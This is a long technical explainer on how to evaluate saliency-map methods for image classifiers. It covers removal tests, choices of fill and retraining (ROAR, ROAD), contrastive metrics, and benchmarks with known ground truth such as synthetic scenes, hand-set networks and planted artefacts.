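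Which method scores best can depend on when the test stops removing pixels. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 patches, which covered 15.7% of the image, because they cared about the most relevant regions and not about how a map orders the background. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that the curve for Integrated Gradients fell by far the most steeply at the start and then stagnated, so a test that stops early would favour it more than one that continues to the end. The same review links such early falls to adversarial examples, in which small changes mislead a network without removing the object, and notes that occlusion and LRP did not have this problem. When the start of the curve and the whole curve favour different methods, the tester should publish the curves and not just the areas.

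### Which output to track

Samek and colleagues track the class the network predicted, as does *RISE* on ImageNet, so neither needs labelled images. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes pixel flipping as tracking the correct class. The two versions differ only when the network misclassifies an image, in which case the curve should follow whichever class the map explains.

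The program must also track the same class's score as patches are removed. If it records the highest score of any class instead, the curve can rise because the network scores a different class highly. Blücher and colleagues illustrate this with an image containing so many replaced squares that the network classifies it as a checkerboard.

Choosing between the softmax score and the logit is harder. Suppose the predicted class leads its only rival by 6 logits, and two patches contribute 3 each. Removing the first patch lowers the softmax score from 0.998 to 0.953, and removing the second lowers it to 0.5. The second drop is ten times as large, though the patches are equally important to the logit. The softmax makes additive evidence look redundant, which penalizes correct maps in the way described above, especially if the test stops early.

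The softmax score can also fall because the fill used to replace pixels raises another class's logit. Using the target class's logit as the score avoids both problems. But that logit can change when the predicted probabilities don't, because a shift shared by all the logits cancels in the softmax. Logits also have no fixed range, so a few images with large values can dominate an average.

The natural output to plot as pixels are removed is the one the method used to compute the map. A map computed from the logit may do poorly on a softmax curve only because it wasn't meant to explain the softmax output. Reporting both the logit and softmax curves is safer when comparing methods that use different outputs.

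### Maps for one class, for any class and for one class over another

Some saliency methods, such as attention rollout, are class-agnostic, meaning they produce the same map whichever class the user asks about. Removal scores on photographs of a single object cannot reveal this, so the tester needs photographs containing objects from two classes. The tester computes a map for each class and checks that removing the top pixels of one map lowers the score for its class much more than the score for the other.

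Even a class-specific map may not explain why the network scored one class above a similar one. Suppose wheels add 2 to the logits of both "sports car" and "convertible", and a fixed roof adds 1 to "sports car" alone. Removing the wheels lowers the "sports car" logit by 2 but leaves its lead over "convertible" at 1. Removing the roof lowers the logit by only 1 but eliminates the lead. A logit-based removal test therefore scores a map higher if it ranks the wheels first, even though only the roof explains why the network chose "sports car" over "convertible".

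*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) proposes four metrics for such questions. Each blacks out the map's top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%, and takes the area under a curve of softmax scores. In the formulas, $x_\alpha$ is the image after blacking out a fraction $\alpha$, $A$ is the predicted class, and $B$ is the next most likely class from the same group, such as another kind of car.

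The contrastive contrastivity score (CCS) compares two classes. The tester computes a map of what favours $B$ over $A$, removes it and records the gap:

$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\left[ f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha) \right]$$

If the map has found the evidence for $B$, the gap should stay large. The class group contrastivity score (CGC) covers "why a sports car and not another car?" It averages the fall in $f_A$ and the mean rise of the classes in its group $G_A$. The pointwise group score (PGS) covers "why a car?" and measures the mean fall across the group:

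$$\text{PGS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\left[ \frac{1}{|G_A|} \sum_{k \in G_A} \big( f_k(x) - f_k(x_\alpha) \big) \right]$$

The contrastive group score (CGS) is used for maps that address questions such as "why a car and not a truck?" It is the average of the mean fall in one group and the mean rise in another.

Elisha and colleagues criticized three earlier contrastive metrics. CDS tracks only class $A$, so it never measures the contrast. CAUC multiplies the classes' scores, which distorts the result if the rival class's score starts low, and it relies on a threshold that suits only maps with many zeros. CDROP has the same problems.

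They tested ten methods on four networks and three datasets. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which some of them had developed, integrates gradients through several layers of the network as well as the input. It came first on all four new metrics. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its CCS was 25.07, compared with 22.64 for Grad-CAM and 13.48 for Integrated Gradients. IIA came third on CDROP. They take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, partly because IIA's maps look focused, but this means they are judging the metric by whether the method they expect to win does.

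CCS also has a weakness, because it doesn't subtract the gap in the intact image. If $A$ starts at 0.90 and $B$ at 0.05, the gap is already 0.85. A map that highlights pixels with no effect on either class leaves the gap at 0.85, while a perfect map can raise it only to about 0.95. The results also give reason for caution. On one vision transformer, attention rollout had a higher CCS (14.66) than a transformer version of Grad-CAM (12.49), although standard rollout cannot distinguish two classes. Elisha and colleagues adapted some methods to the contrastive questions, so their rollout maps may have differed from the standard ones.

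They also conclude from the higher PGS and CGS values that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the formulas have different ranges. Softmax scores sum to one, so PGS as defined cannot exceed 0.2 for a group of five classes. The published values of around 46 therefore cannot be percentages for groups of that size. It is safer to compare methods within one metric, alongside the starting gap and a random ranking.

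## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

Most classifiers need a value at every pixel, so a program that removes part of an image has to fill the gap with, for example, black, the mean colour or a guess from the neighbouring pixels. The class score may then drop because the evidence is gone or because the filled image is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and a removal test measures only the total drop.

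The four-patch example shows how this can reverse a result. Map 1 ranks the patches correctly and has an AOPC of 0.56. Map 2 wrongly puts C first and has an AOPC of 0.46. Suppose that a black square at C looks like part of another object, so covering C lowers the score by 0.4 more than the 0.1 that C contributes. Suppose also that the score cannot fall below 0.1.

| Map and order | Intact | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | AOPC |
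|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1: A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Map 2: C, A, B, D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

Map 2 now scores better than map 1, and the safeguards from the last section don't help. The expected score of a random order rises from 0.40 to 0.48, which halves map 1's lead over a random order. Map 2 also has the higher SRG, the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves, by 0.24 to 0.16. With this fill, covering C does change the output, so C counts as important in any score computed from the outputs.

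### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the confound by making the altered images familiar to the network. They called their test ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Train a classifier and compute a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In every image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the mean colour.
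3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels.

The faster accuracy falls, the better the saliency method. The result scores the method over a whole dataset, not individual maps.

ResNet-50 classifies 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

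On each of three datasets, removing the pixels that gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation maps ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels. These methods also did no better than an edge detector, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of those maps, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. The pixels these two ranked highest tended to cover whole objects, while those the other methods ranked highest were scattered over the image.

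Squaring a single map, without averaging, made the three basic methods perform slightly better than random. Squaring discards the signs, so part of their failure probably came from ranking pixels with strongly negative scores last. Anyone who runs ROAR should therefore try both signed and absolute scores before rejecting a method.

Retraining takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets at five removal levels, then repeated the test keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. This took 540 altered datasets with five networks each, or 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels, with three runs each, and used the small images of CIFAR-10 because that many runs on ImageNet were infeasible.

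### What the retrained network learns

ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy stays high, that is weaker evidence that the original network didn't rely on those pixels. A faithful map for the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would highlight the snow, so ROAR would remove it. The new network could then learn to recognise the animals instead, which would keep accuracy high and give the faithful map a poor score.

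Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has this problem. They generated data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the label, and ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the other 12. With retraining, it held until 75% of the inputs were gone. They conclude that a test without retraining rewards a completely wrong ranking. But the data followed the formula

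$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

where $z$ determines the label, $\mathbf{a}$ is nonzero for the four informative inputs only, and $\eta$ is noise that all 16 inputs share. A linear model fitted to such data gives weight to the other 12 inputs because they help it to subtract the shared noise. The original model did use them, and its accuracy fell for that reason. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative inputs alone. ROAR therefore measures where the data hold information about the label, which need not be where a particular classifier looks.

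Redundancy causes a similar problem. If two regions carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. Hooker and colleagues measure accuracy at several removal levels, hoping to see a sudden drop when the last copy disappears.

The new network can also learn from the shape and position of the painted-over area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which the class is whether an object appears on the left or right of the image. A good map highlights the object, and the program paints over it. The retrained network can then read the class from the position of the painted-over area, so accuracy stays perfect and the good map fails the test.

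Rong and colleagues describe this mask leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ of removed pixels and the filled image $x'$,

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side largely determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask's shape. The last is the information about the class that the mask would add if the filled image were already known.

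In the left-or-right task, the class is one bit, and the mask alone determines it. If the fill is an obvious black patch, the mask adds no information beyond what the filled image already shows, so the terms are 0, 1 and 0, and the retrained network can still recover the full bit. If the fill blends in so well that nobody can locate the hole, the terms are 0, 1 and 1, and the total is correctly 0.

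Rong and colleagues measured the leak on real images by training a ResNet-18 on only the masks for CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for networks given the full images. They also found that a small network could tell mean-colour fill from original pixels almost without error, so this fill does almost nothing to offset the leak.

This leakage weakens ROAR's finding that common saliency methods do worse than random. Holes drawn from a saliency map can reveal a lot about the class, so the retrained network stays accurate and the method scores badly, whereas random holes reveal nothing about the class. Leakage is less of a concern without retraining because the original network has not learned to use the shapes of holes, though it may still classify a dog-shaped hole as a dog.

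### Filling from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues proposed a fill that is harder to spot, which they call noisy linear imputation. It interpolates from the surrounding image, setting each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x \;+\; \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

If the four direct neighbours have the value 0.6 and the four diagonal ones 0.3, the fill is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When some neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise exact averages.

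To compare the new fill with the mean colour, they ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 and computed the rank correlation between versions of the test.

| Versions of the test compared | Mean colour | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

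SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients ranked last among four variants of Integrated Gradients in MoRF order and first in LeRF order when the removed pixels were filled with the mean colour and the classifier was retrained. It ranked first in both orders when the pixels were filled by interpolation.

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the rankings once the fill was less obvious. They named their test ROAD, for Remove and Debias. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware. ROAD also tests the original classifier, which matters more than speed for judging whether a map is faithful to that classifier.

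The evidence for ROAD has limits. All eight methods tested were versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, though results on the larger photographs of Food-101 were similar. A correlation of about 0.6 also leaves plenty of disagreement. Rong and colleagues note that full agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

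Interpolation also biases the test toward smooth maps. In CIFAR-10, the values of directly adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.89, so the fill for an isolated pixel is close to its original value. Following a speckled map therefore removes little information, while following a smooth map removes whole regions that interpolation cannot rebuild from their borders. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR and ROAD. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised its ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM. Smoothing adds no information about the classifier, so much of that gain may come from how pixels are removed. A tester can reduce the bias by removing patches of a fixed size or by smoothing all the maps equally before comparing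 them.

### Generated fills, fine-tuning and measuring the artefact

Interpolation fills a large hole with a smooth smear, which is itself unusual in a photograph. A generative model can produce a more realistic fill. Rong and colleagues tried one but preferred interpolation, partly because it doesn't require training another model. Realistic fills can also distort the score. If the program removes a dog's head, the generator may paint another in its place, and the score then stays high even though the original evidence is gone. The result also depends on what the generator learned from its training images.

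Fine-tuning one copy of the classifier on images with random holes would be a compromise between ROAR and no retraining. Random holes carry no information about the class, so their shapes would not help the copy classify images, and the same copy can be used to test every saliency method. But the scores would then apply to the copy rather than the original. The tester would need to check at least that the two give similar outputs on intact images, though this would not prove that they use the same evidence.

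*DECAF* (You, 2026) separates the artefact from the evidence instead of trying to prevent the artefact. The method takes two images that differ in one respect, such as the same object on two backgrounds, and gradually reveals both, starting from the same blank image. At each stage it records the difference between the two outputs. If the outputs differ by less than a chosen threshold once both images are complete, any earlier difference counts as fragility. If the final difference is larger, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. With a threshold of 0.05, a pair that differs by 0.30 halfway and by 0.02 at the end contributes 0.30 to fragility at the halfway stage.

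You's test of 72 networks on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs with exchangeable backgrounds, varied only how the images were revealed. The total response rose by nearly 80%, but evidence barely changed and fragility grew more than fourfold. A measure of response size alone would have made the background look much more important for no good reason. You cautions that fragility can arise for reasons other than off-distribution images, for example when a pair lies close to a decision boundary.

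### Small differences in ROAD scores

Researchers in 2026 often add ROAD to other tests when they present a new method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a form of Integrated Gradients whose path adds an image's coarse structure before its fine detail, and compared it with nine other methods on ImageNet. Its closest rival was Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path starts from a blurred copy of the image.

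| ROAD score | Method | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF (lower is better) | Spectral | 0.0273 | 0.0234 | 0.0409 |
| | Blur | 0.0265 | 0.0209 | 0.0410 |
| LeRF minus MoRF (higher is better) | Spectral | 0.2673 | 0.3011 | 0.3104 |
| | Blur | 0.2523 | 0.2771 | 0.3027 |

Each figure is an average over three runs with different random noise, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.003. The MoRF differences are 0.0008, 0.0025 and 0.0001, so repeating the test could change which method comes first. The differences in the combined score are 0.008 to 0.024, which noise in the fill is unlikely to explain. The runs differed only in that noise and in the order in which the program removed pixels, so they don't show how much the scores would change with other photographs.

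The same paper shows how much a ranking can change between tests. SAMP, one of the ten methods, came third on ResNet-18 by the difference between ordinary insertion and deletion scores, but eighth by the combined ROAD score. It concentrates its scores on a few pixels, and Kim and colleagues describe its maps as speckled, so interpolation may have restored many of the isolated pixels that the test removed. This explanation is uncertain because Kim and colleagues call their fill a "fixed imputer", and Rong and colleagues use "fixed" for a constant colour.

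Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026), in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, ran ROAD on a segmentation network, not a classifier, that outlines burn scars in satellite images. Their own method had the highest LeRF score, 0.657, and the weakest of the nine methods scored 0.527. Five methods in between, including Integrated Gradients and RISE, scored from 0.620 to 0.629, each with a reported variability of about 0.01. The test separated the best and worst methods from the rest but gives little reason to rank those five. Comparing two methods image by image would distinguish them better than comparing their averages, because each comparison would use the same image, whether easy or difficult. Ma and colleagues also note that ROAD reduces some of the artefacts of removing pixels but does not eliminate every shift away from the training images.

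### Masking attention in a breast MRI classifier

Vision transformers can leave out the removed patches without needing a replacement colour. Attention masking sets the attention weights of those patches to zero and rescales the rest so that they still sum to one. If a patch attends to three others with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. An ordinary convolutional network has no equivalent, because its filters need a number at every position.

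Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared attention masking with three ordinary fills on breast MRI scans. Each of the 1,022 samples showed one breast and was labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer on 792 samples, validated it on 114 and tested it on 116. The transformer processes a three-dimensional scan as a series of slices, then combines information from all of them.

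The study covered seven saliency methods. Five are class-specific: Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and three methods that combine class gradients with attention weights (Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR). The other two, attention rollout and the last layer's attention weights, are class-agnostic.

The black and white fills were extreme. After normalization, most values in a scan lie within a few standard deviations of zero, but black was −10 and white was +10, both outside the range of the test scans. The third fill was the lowest intensity in each scan. The program removed patches in steps of 5% and averaged the network's confidence over the curve, so a lower deletion score is better. These are the scores for the five class-specific methods, with GMAR in two versions that gave the same results to three decimal places:

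| Ranking of patches | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black fill, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random ranking scored 0.355. Based on this fill alone, no method clearly beat the random ranking. All these scores are close to 0.333, the average over the three classes for a network that gives every scan the same output. This suggests that a few black patches destroyed the prediction wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336.

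With the lowest-intensity fill, the best method beat random by 0.153, nearly as much as with attention masking (0.176) and more than with white (0.077) or black (0.009). Much of the improvement over black and white may therefore come from using a value that occurs in real scans.

In the table, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM were the top two methods under every fill, and the differences between them were small compared with the 95% confidence intervals. The fill mainly affected how clearly these two stood out from the other methods and from the random baseline. These results support a narrower claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the fill.

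With attention masking, Grad-CAM also had the best insertion score, 0.637 against 0.505 for random. Gradient Attention Rollout scored slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion when the test stopped after 30% of the patches (0.110 against 0.117). The published deletion scores for GMAR with attention masking are inconsistent, at 0.412 in the comparison of fills and about 0.445 in a separate table.

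The two leading methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, seem to owe much of their advantage to information about the target class. To compare them fairly with methods that cannot distinguish classes, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Gradient Attention Rollout's worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as ordinary attention rollout at 0.413. However, the averaged versions also used absolute gradients instead of only positive ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of class information.

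The study covers one task, one network and 116 test samples, and the network's accuracy was only 57%. Poolpol and colleagues reply that a map should be faithful to a network whether or not the network is accurate. That is true by definition, but an inaccurate network may rely on weak or scattered evidence, leaving less for a good map to show, so the ranking may not hold for stronger classifiers. Attention masking can also have the original confound, because a scan with half its patches missing may still be off-distribution for a transformer trained only on complete scans.

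### Matching the fill to the classifier and the question

The right fill depends on what the tester wants to know and on whether the network can ignore a patch.

| Question | Classifier | Suitable fill |
|---|---|---|
| Would the decision change if someone covered this area? | Any | The actual covering, such as a black box |
| Did the network rely on what is in this area? | Vision transformer | Attention masking |
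| Did the network rely on what is in this area? | Convolutional network | Interpolation from neighbours, in patches |
| Does this area hold information about the label that the rest of the image lacks? | Any that the tester can afford to retrain | Interpolation, with retraining |

If the question is how a network responds when part of an image is covered, its reaction to an unfamiliar black box is part of the answer. Hospital staff who black out patient details on scans, for example, need to know how a classifier responds to black boxes. The same reaction is an error when the question is what the network relies on, and a constant fill should then at least lie within the range of values the network was trained on.

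A tester should report results for at least two fills with different weaknesses. A constant colour creates hard edges, interpolation restores isolated pixels, and attention masking leaves the transformer with fewer patches than usual. If a map scores better than the others under two of these fills, a flaw in one fill probably doesn't explain the result. If the ranking differs between fills, the tester should publish both results and check which pixels each map removed first, because interpolation affects speckled and smooth maps differently.

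Each score also needs to be compared with that of a random ranking tested with the same fill. In the MRI study, Gradient Attention Rollout's scores with black fill and with attention masking differed by only 0.010, but only the attention-masking score was far from its random baseline. A high random score doesn't prove that a fill is good, because a fill that restores the missing evidence also keeps the network's confidence high. The tester can check for this by using the fill to remove a whole object from a few photographs and confirming that the class score falls.

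## Testing maps on classifiers whose evidence is known

A removal test has to alter an image to find out what the classifier used. Researchers can instead build the images, the labels or the network so that they know in advance what the decision should depend on, then check whether the map highlights it. Building the images determines which evidence could lead to the right label, but a trained network may use only part of that evidence, or something the researchers overlooked.

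### Pasting objects into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them at random positions into scenes from another. They combined ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, in every pairing, to make 100,000 images. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A pasted dog should matter a great deal to the object network and very little to the scene network.

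They checked that each network relied on the part of the image it was trained to classify. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to chance. This second check is weaker because a network may fail on such images due to their being unlike its training data, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*

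A blank map would correctly give the dog no importance in the scene network, so Yang and Kim scored differences between maps:

- The model contrast score is the object's average score in the object network's map minus its average score in the scene network's map. Grad-CAM did best among the saliency methods.
- The input dependence rate is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the pasted object a lower score than the patch of scenery it covers. Random regions get about 50%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best.
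- The input independence rate uses a dog whose pixels a program has adjusted until adding it barely changes any logit. It is the share of images in which the average score of that area changes by less than 10%. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the dog much higher scores than the scenery in over 80% of images.

They also varied how informative the dog was. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them cut accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten scene classes, removing them cut that accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this drop in its importance, while Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's outline throughout.

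The plain gradient did well on the second and third scores and poorly on the first, so it seldom highlighted irrelevant objects but also responded little when an object became relevant. All three scores measure false alarms, so none would reveal that a map misses important evidence. Yang and Kim acknowledge that a method that succeeds here may still produce incorrect maps of real photographs, but they expect one that fails an easy test to fail harder ones too. The results are therefore a reason to distrust Guided Backpropagation on ordinary classifiers, but only weak support for trusting Grad-CAM.

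### Rendering scenes with removable parts

Computer graphics give the designer more control. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used rendered scenes with questions about them. The answer to "What colour is the small cube?" depends on the cube, whatever else is in the picture, so the region a map should highlight is known for each question. They compared ten methods and reported that some of their findings contradict earlier comparisons. The test still assumes that the network answers by using the objects the question is about.

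Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, tested that kind of assumption by removing parts of the object. They rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The renderer can leave out a part without creating a gap to fill. They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, counting every species that had all the remaining parts as a correct answer, so a bird without a beak was not off-distribution.

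Two or three parts may be enough to identify a species, so the design of the birds doesn't show which parts a network uses. To find out, Hesse and colleagues removed each part in turn and recorded how far the class logit fell. They added up the map's scores within each part and computed the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between these sums and the falls, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

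Suppose a map ranks the parts in the order beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, and the logit falls most for the wings, then the beak, tail, feet and eyes. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.9, which gives a score of 0.95. A random map scores 0.5 on average.

Other checks kept only the highlighted parts, removed only those parts, or compared the maps for two species that each shared different parts with the bird. Hesse and colleagues applied the checks to 24 combinations of explanation method and network. All of them were weak on the single-part test, where the maps tended to pick out the important parts but did not rank them reliably. Among methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss parts, perhaps because the parts were small and the maps coarse. The highest overall score went to BagNet, which classifies an image by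 adding up evidence from small patches and is therefore well suited to a map of separate scores. This result suggests that the choice of network can matter as much as the choice of method.

Like other removal tests, the single-part test can give a correct map too low a score when different parts provide overlapping evidence. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified classifier in which each part acts separately.

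More realistic backgrounds and textures hardly changed the results, because the networks learned to ignore them. But methods scored consistently better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and some, such as RISE and gradient times input, ranked differently on the two networks. Since the ranking changed between two networks trained on the same invented birds, there is little reason to expect it to hold for a network that classifies X-rays.

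### Setting the network's weights by hand

When researchers set a network's weights by hand, they know exactly what it computes. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each do one thing, much as a unit test checks a single function. One computes a weighted sum. In another, some features cancel the effect of others, and in a third, one feature changes the weight of another. Two more compute logical AND and OR. These networks take lists of numbers, not images.

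Two of the methods estimate Shapley values, the shares that the Shapley–Shubik method assigns. Shapley sampling switches the features on in random orders, while KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear model to the network's outputs. LIME also fits a linear model, using altered copies of the input. The table gives the mean squared error of the scores, so lower is better. The last column gives the error for ordinary networks trained on the same data as the hand-set cancellation network.

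| Method | Weighted sum | Changing weight | AND | OR | Cancellation, hand-set | Cancellation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 3.287 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
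| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

Every method in the table handled the weighted sum, but none handled every case. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, so KernelSHAP's much larger errors on AND and OR probably come from its approximation rather than from Shapley values themselves.

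Even here, the "correct" scores depend on a definition of importance. Lee and colleagues derived them by resetting inputs to a baseline, usually zero.

The cancellation test also compares hand-set networks with trained ones. When one feature cancels another in the hand-set network, the gradients of the hidden units fall to zero and gradient-based methods give both features no credit. These methods made smaller errors on the trained networks, possibly because training spreads the cancellation over many units, while KernelSHAP and LIME did worse there. Lee and colleagues do not claim that errors on the hand-set network predict errors on a photograph classifier, and they are a poor guide because the results differed even between two kinds of network doing the same simple task.

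Hand-set networks are better at exposing faulty software. In one test, some inputs add the same amount to every class's logit and therefore cannot affect the softmax scores. DeepLIFT should assign these inputs zero attribution, but the version in Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalization step to the softmax scores, whereas the original method recommends it for logits. Applying the step to the logits reduced the error to zero. On an ordinary classifier, nobody could have distinguished such an error from an odd but accurate map.

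### Making an artefact the only useful evidence

Zhou and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way on real photographs but changed the labels. They took pairs of easily confused bird species and reassigned every label by a coin flip, so nothing about the birds predicted the new labels. They then altered only the images newly labelled positive, by blurring the edges, dimming the centre, shifting the hue of a stripe, adding noise to a stripe or printing a watermark. A network that labels over 95% of new images correctly must be using the alteration, because using the birds alone would give only 50% accuracy.

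Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch, and 70 of them passed 95%. For these networks they measured the share of each map's total, in absolute values, that fell in the region $F$ where the alteration could appear:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

They computed this for unaltered images too, since a network can label an image negative because it lacks the watermark. The evidence is then the region where the watermark would have been.

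The expected share was close to 100%, but none of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, here a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values) reached it consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a map with evenly spread scores. The maps usually marked a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, so they could mislead someone about why the network gave a negative answer.

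In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability $r$, so the birds still partly predicted the label. By their Shapley calculation, the alteration should then get at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit in a near-perfect network, or 80% when $r$ is 0.7. SHAP followed the expected pattern for watermarks, and the gradient did so only on watermarked images. No method followed it for the other alterations.

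Expecting 100% may be too strict for some maps. High accuracy shows that the alteration determines nearly every label, but the bird can still affect the logit without changing the label. A network trained on random labels may also have memorized some of the birds. A gradient map that shows these effects is accurate. A map that fails to mark the alteration clearly is still faulty, but 69% is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems.

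### Evidence that nobody suspects

Zhou and colleagues describe a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. If cancer is also more common in its images than in a general hospital's, a network trained on both may learn to predict cancer from the stamp. An engineer who suspects this can test it without a saliency map by comparing the network's outputs on images with and without the stamp. Maps would be most valuable for finding artefacts that nobody thought to check.

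It therefore matters whether a map still works when the artefact is faint. Zhou and colleagues varied the strength of each alteration but kept its region the same. SHAP marked watermarks better as they became more visible, and no other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend. SHAP on watermarks, the most successful combination, therefore worked worst on faint watermarks, where a person would most need help.

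Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained networks to tell dogs from birds on images whose backgrounds always matched the animal. They held that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found it highly accurate when given the background alone, the animal alone or both. A map that highlighted the animal could therefore have been right. In the 2020 study, people also judged classifiers with the help of saliency maps, but they failed to identify the defective classifiers from the maps and relied mainly on the predicted labels.

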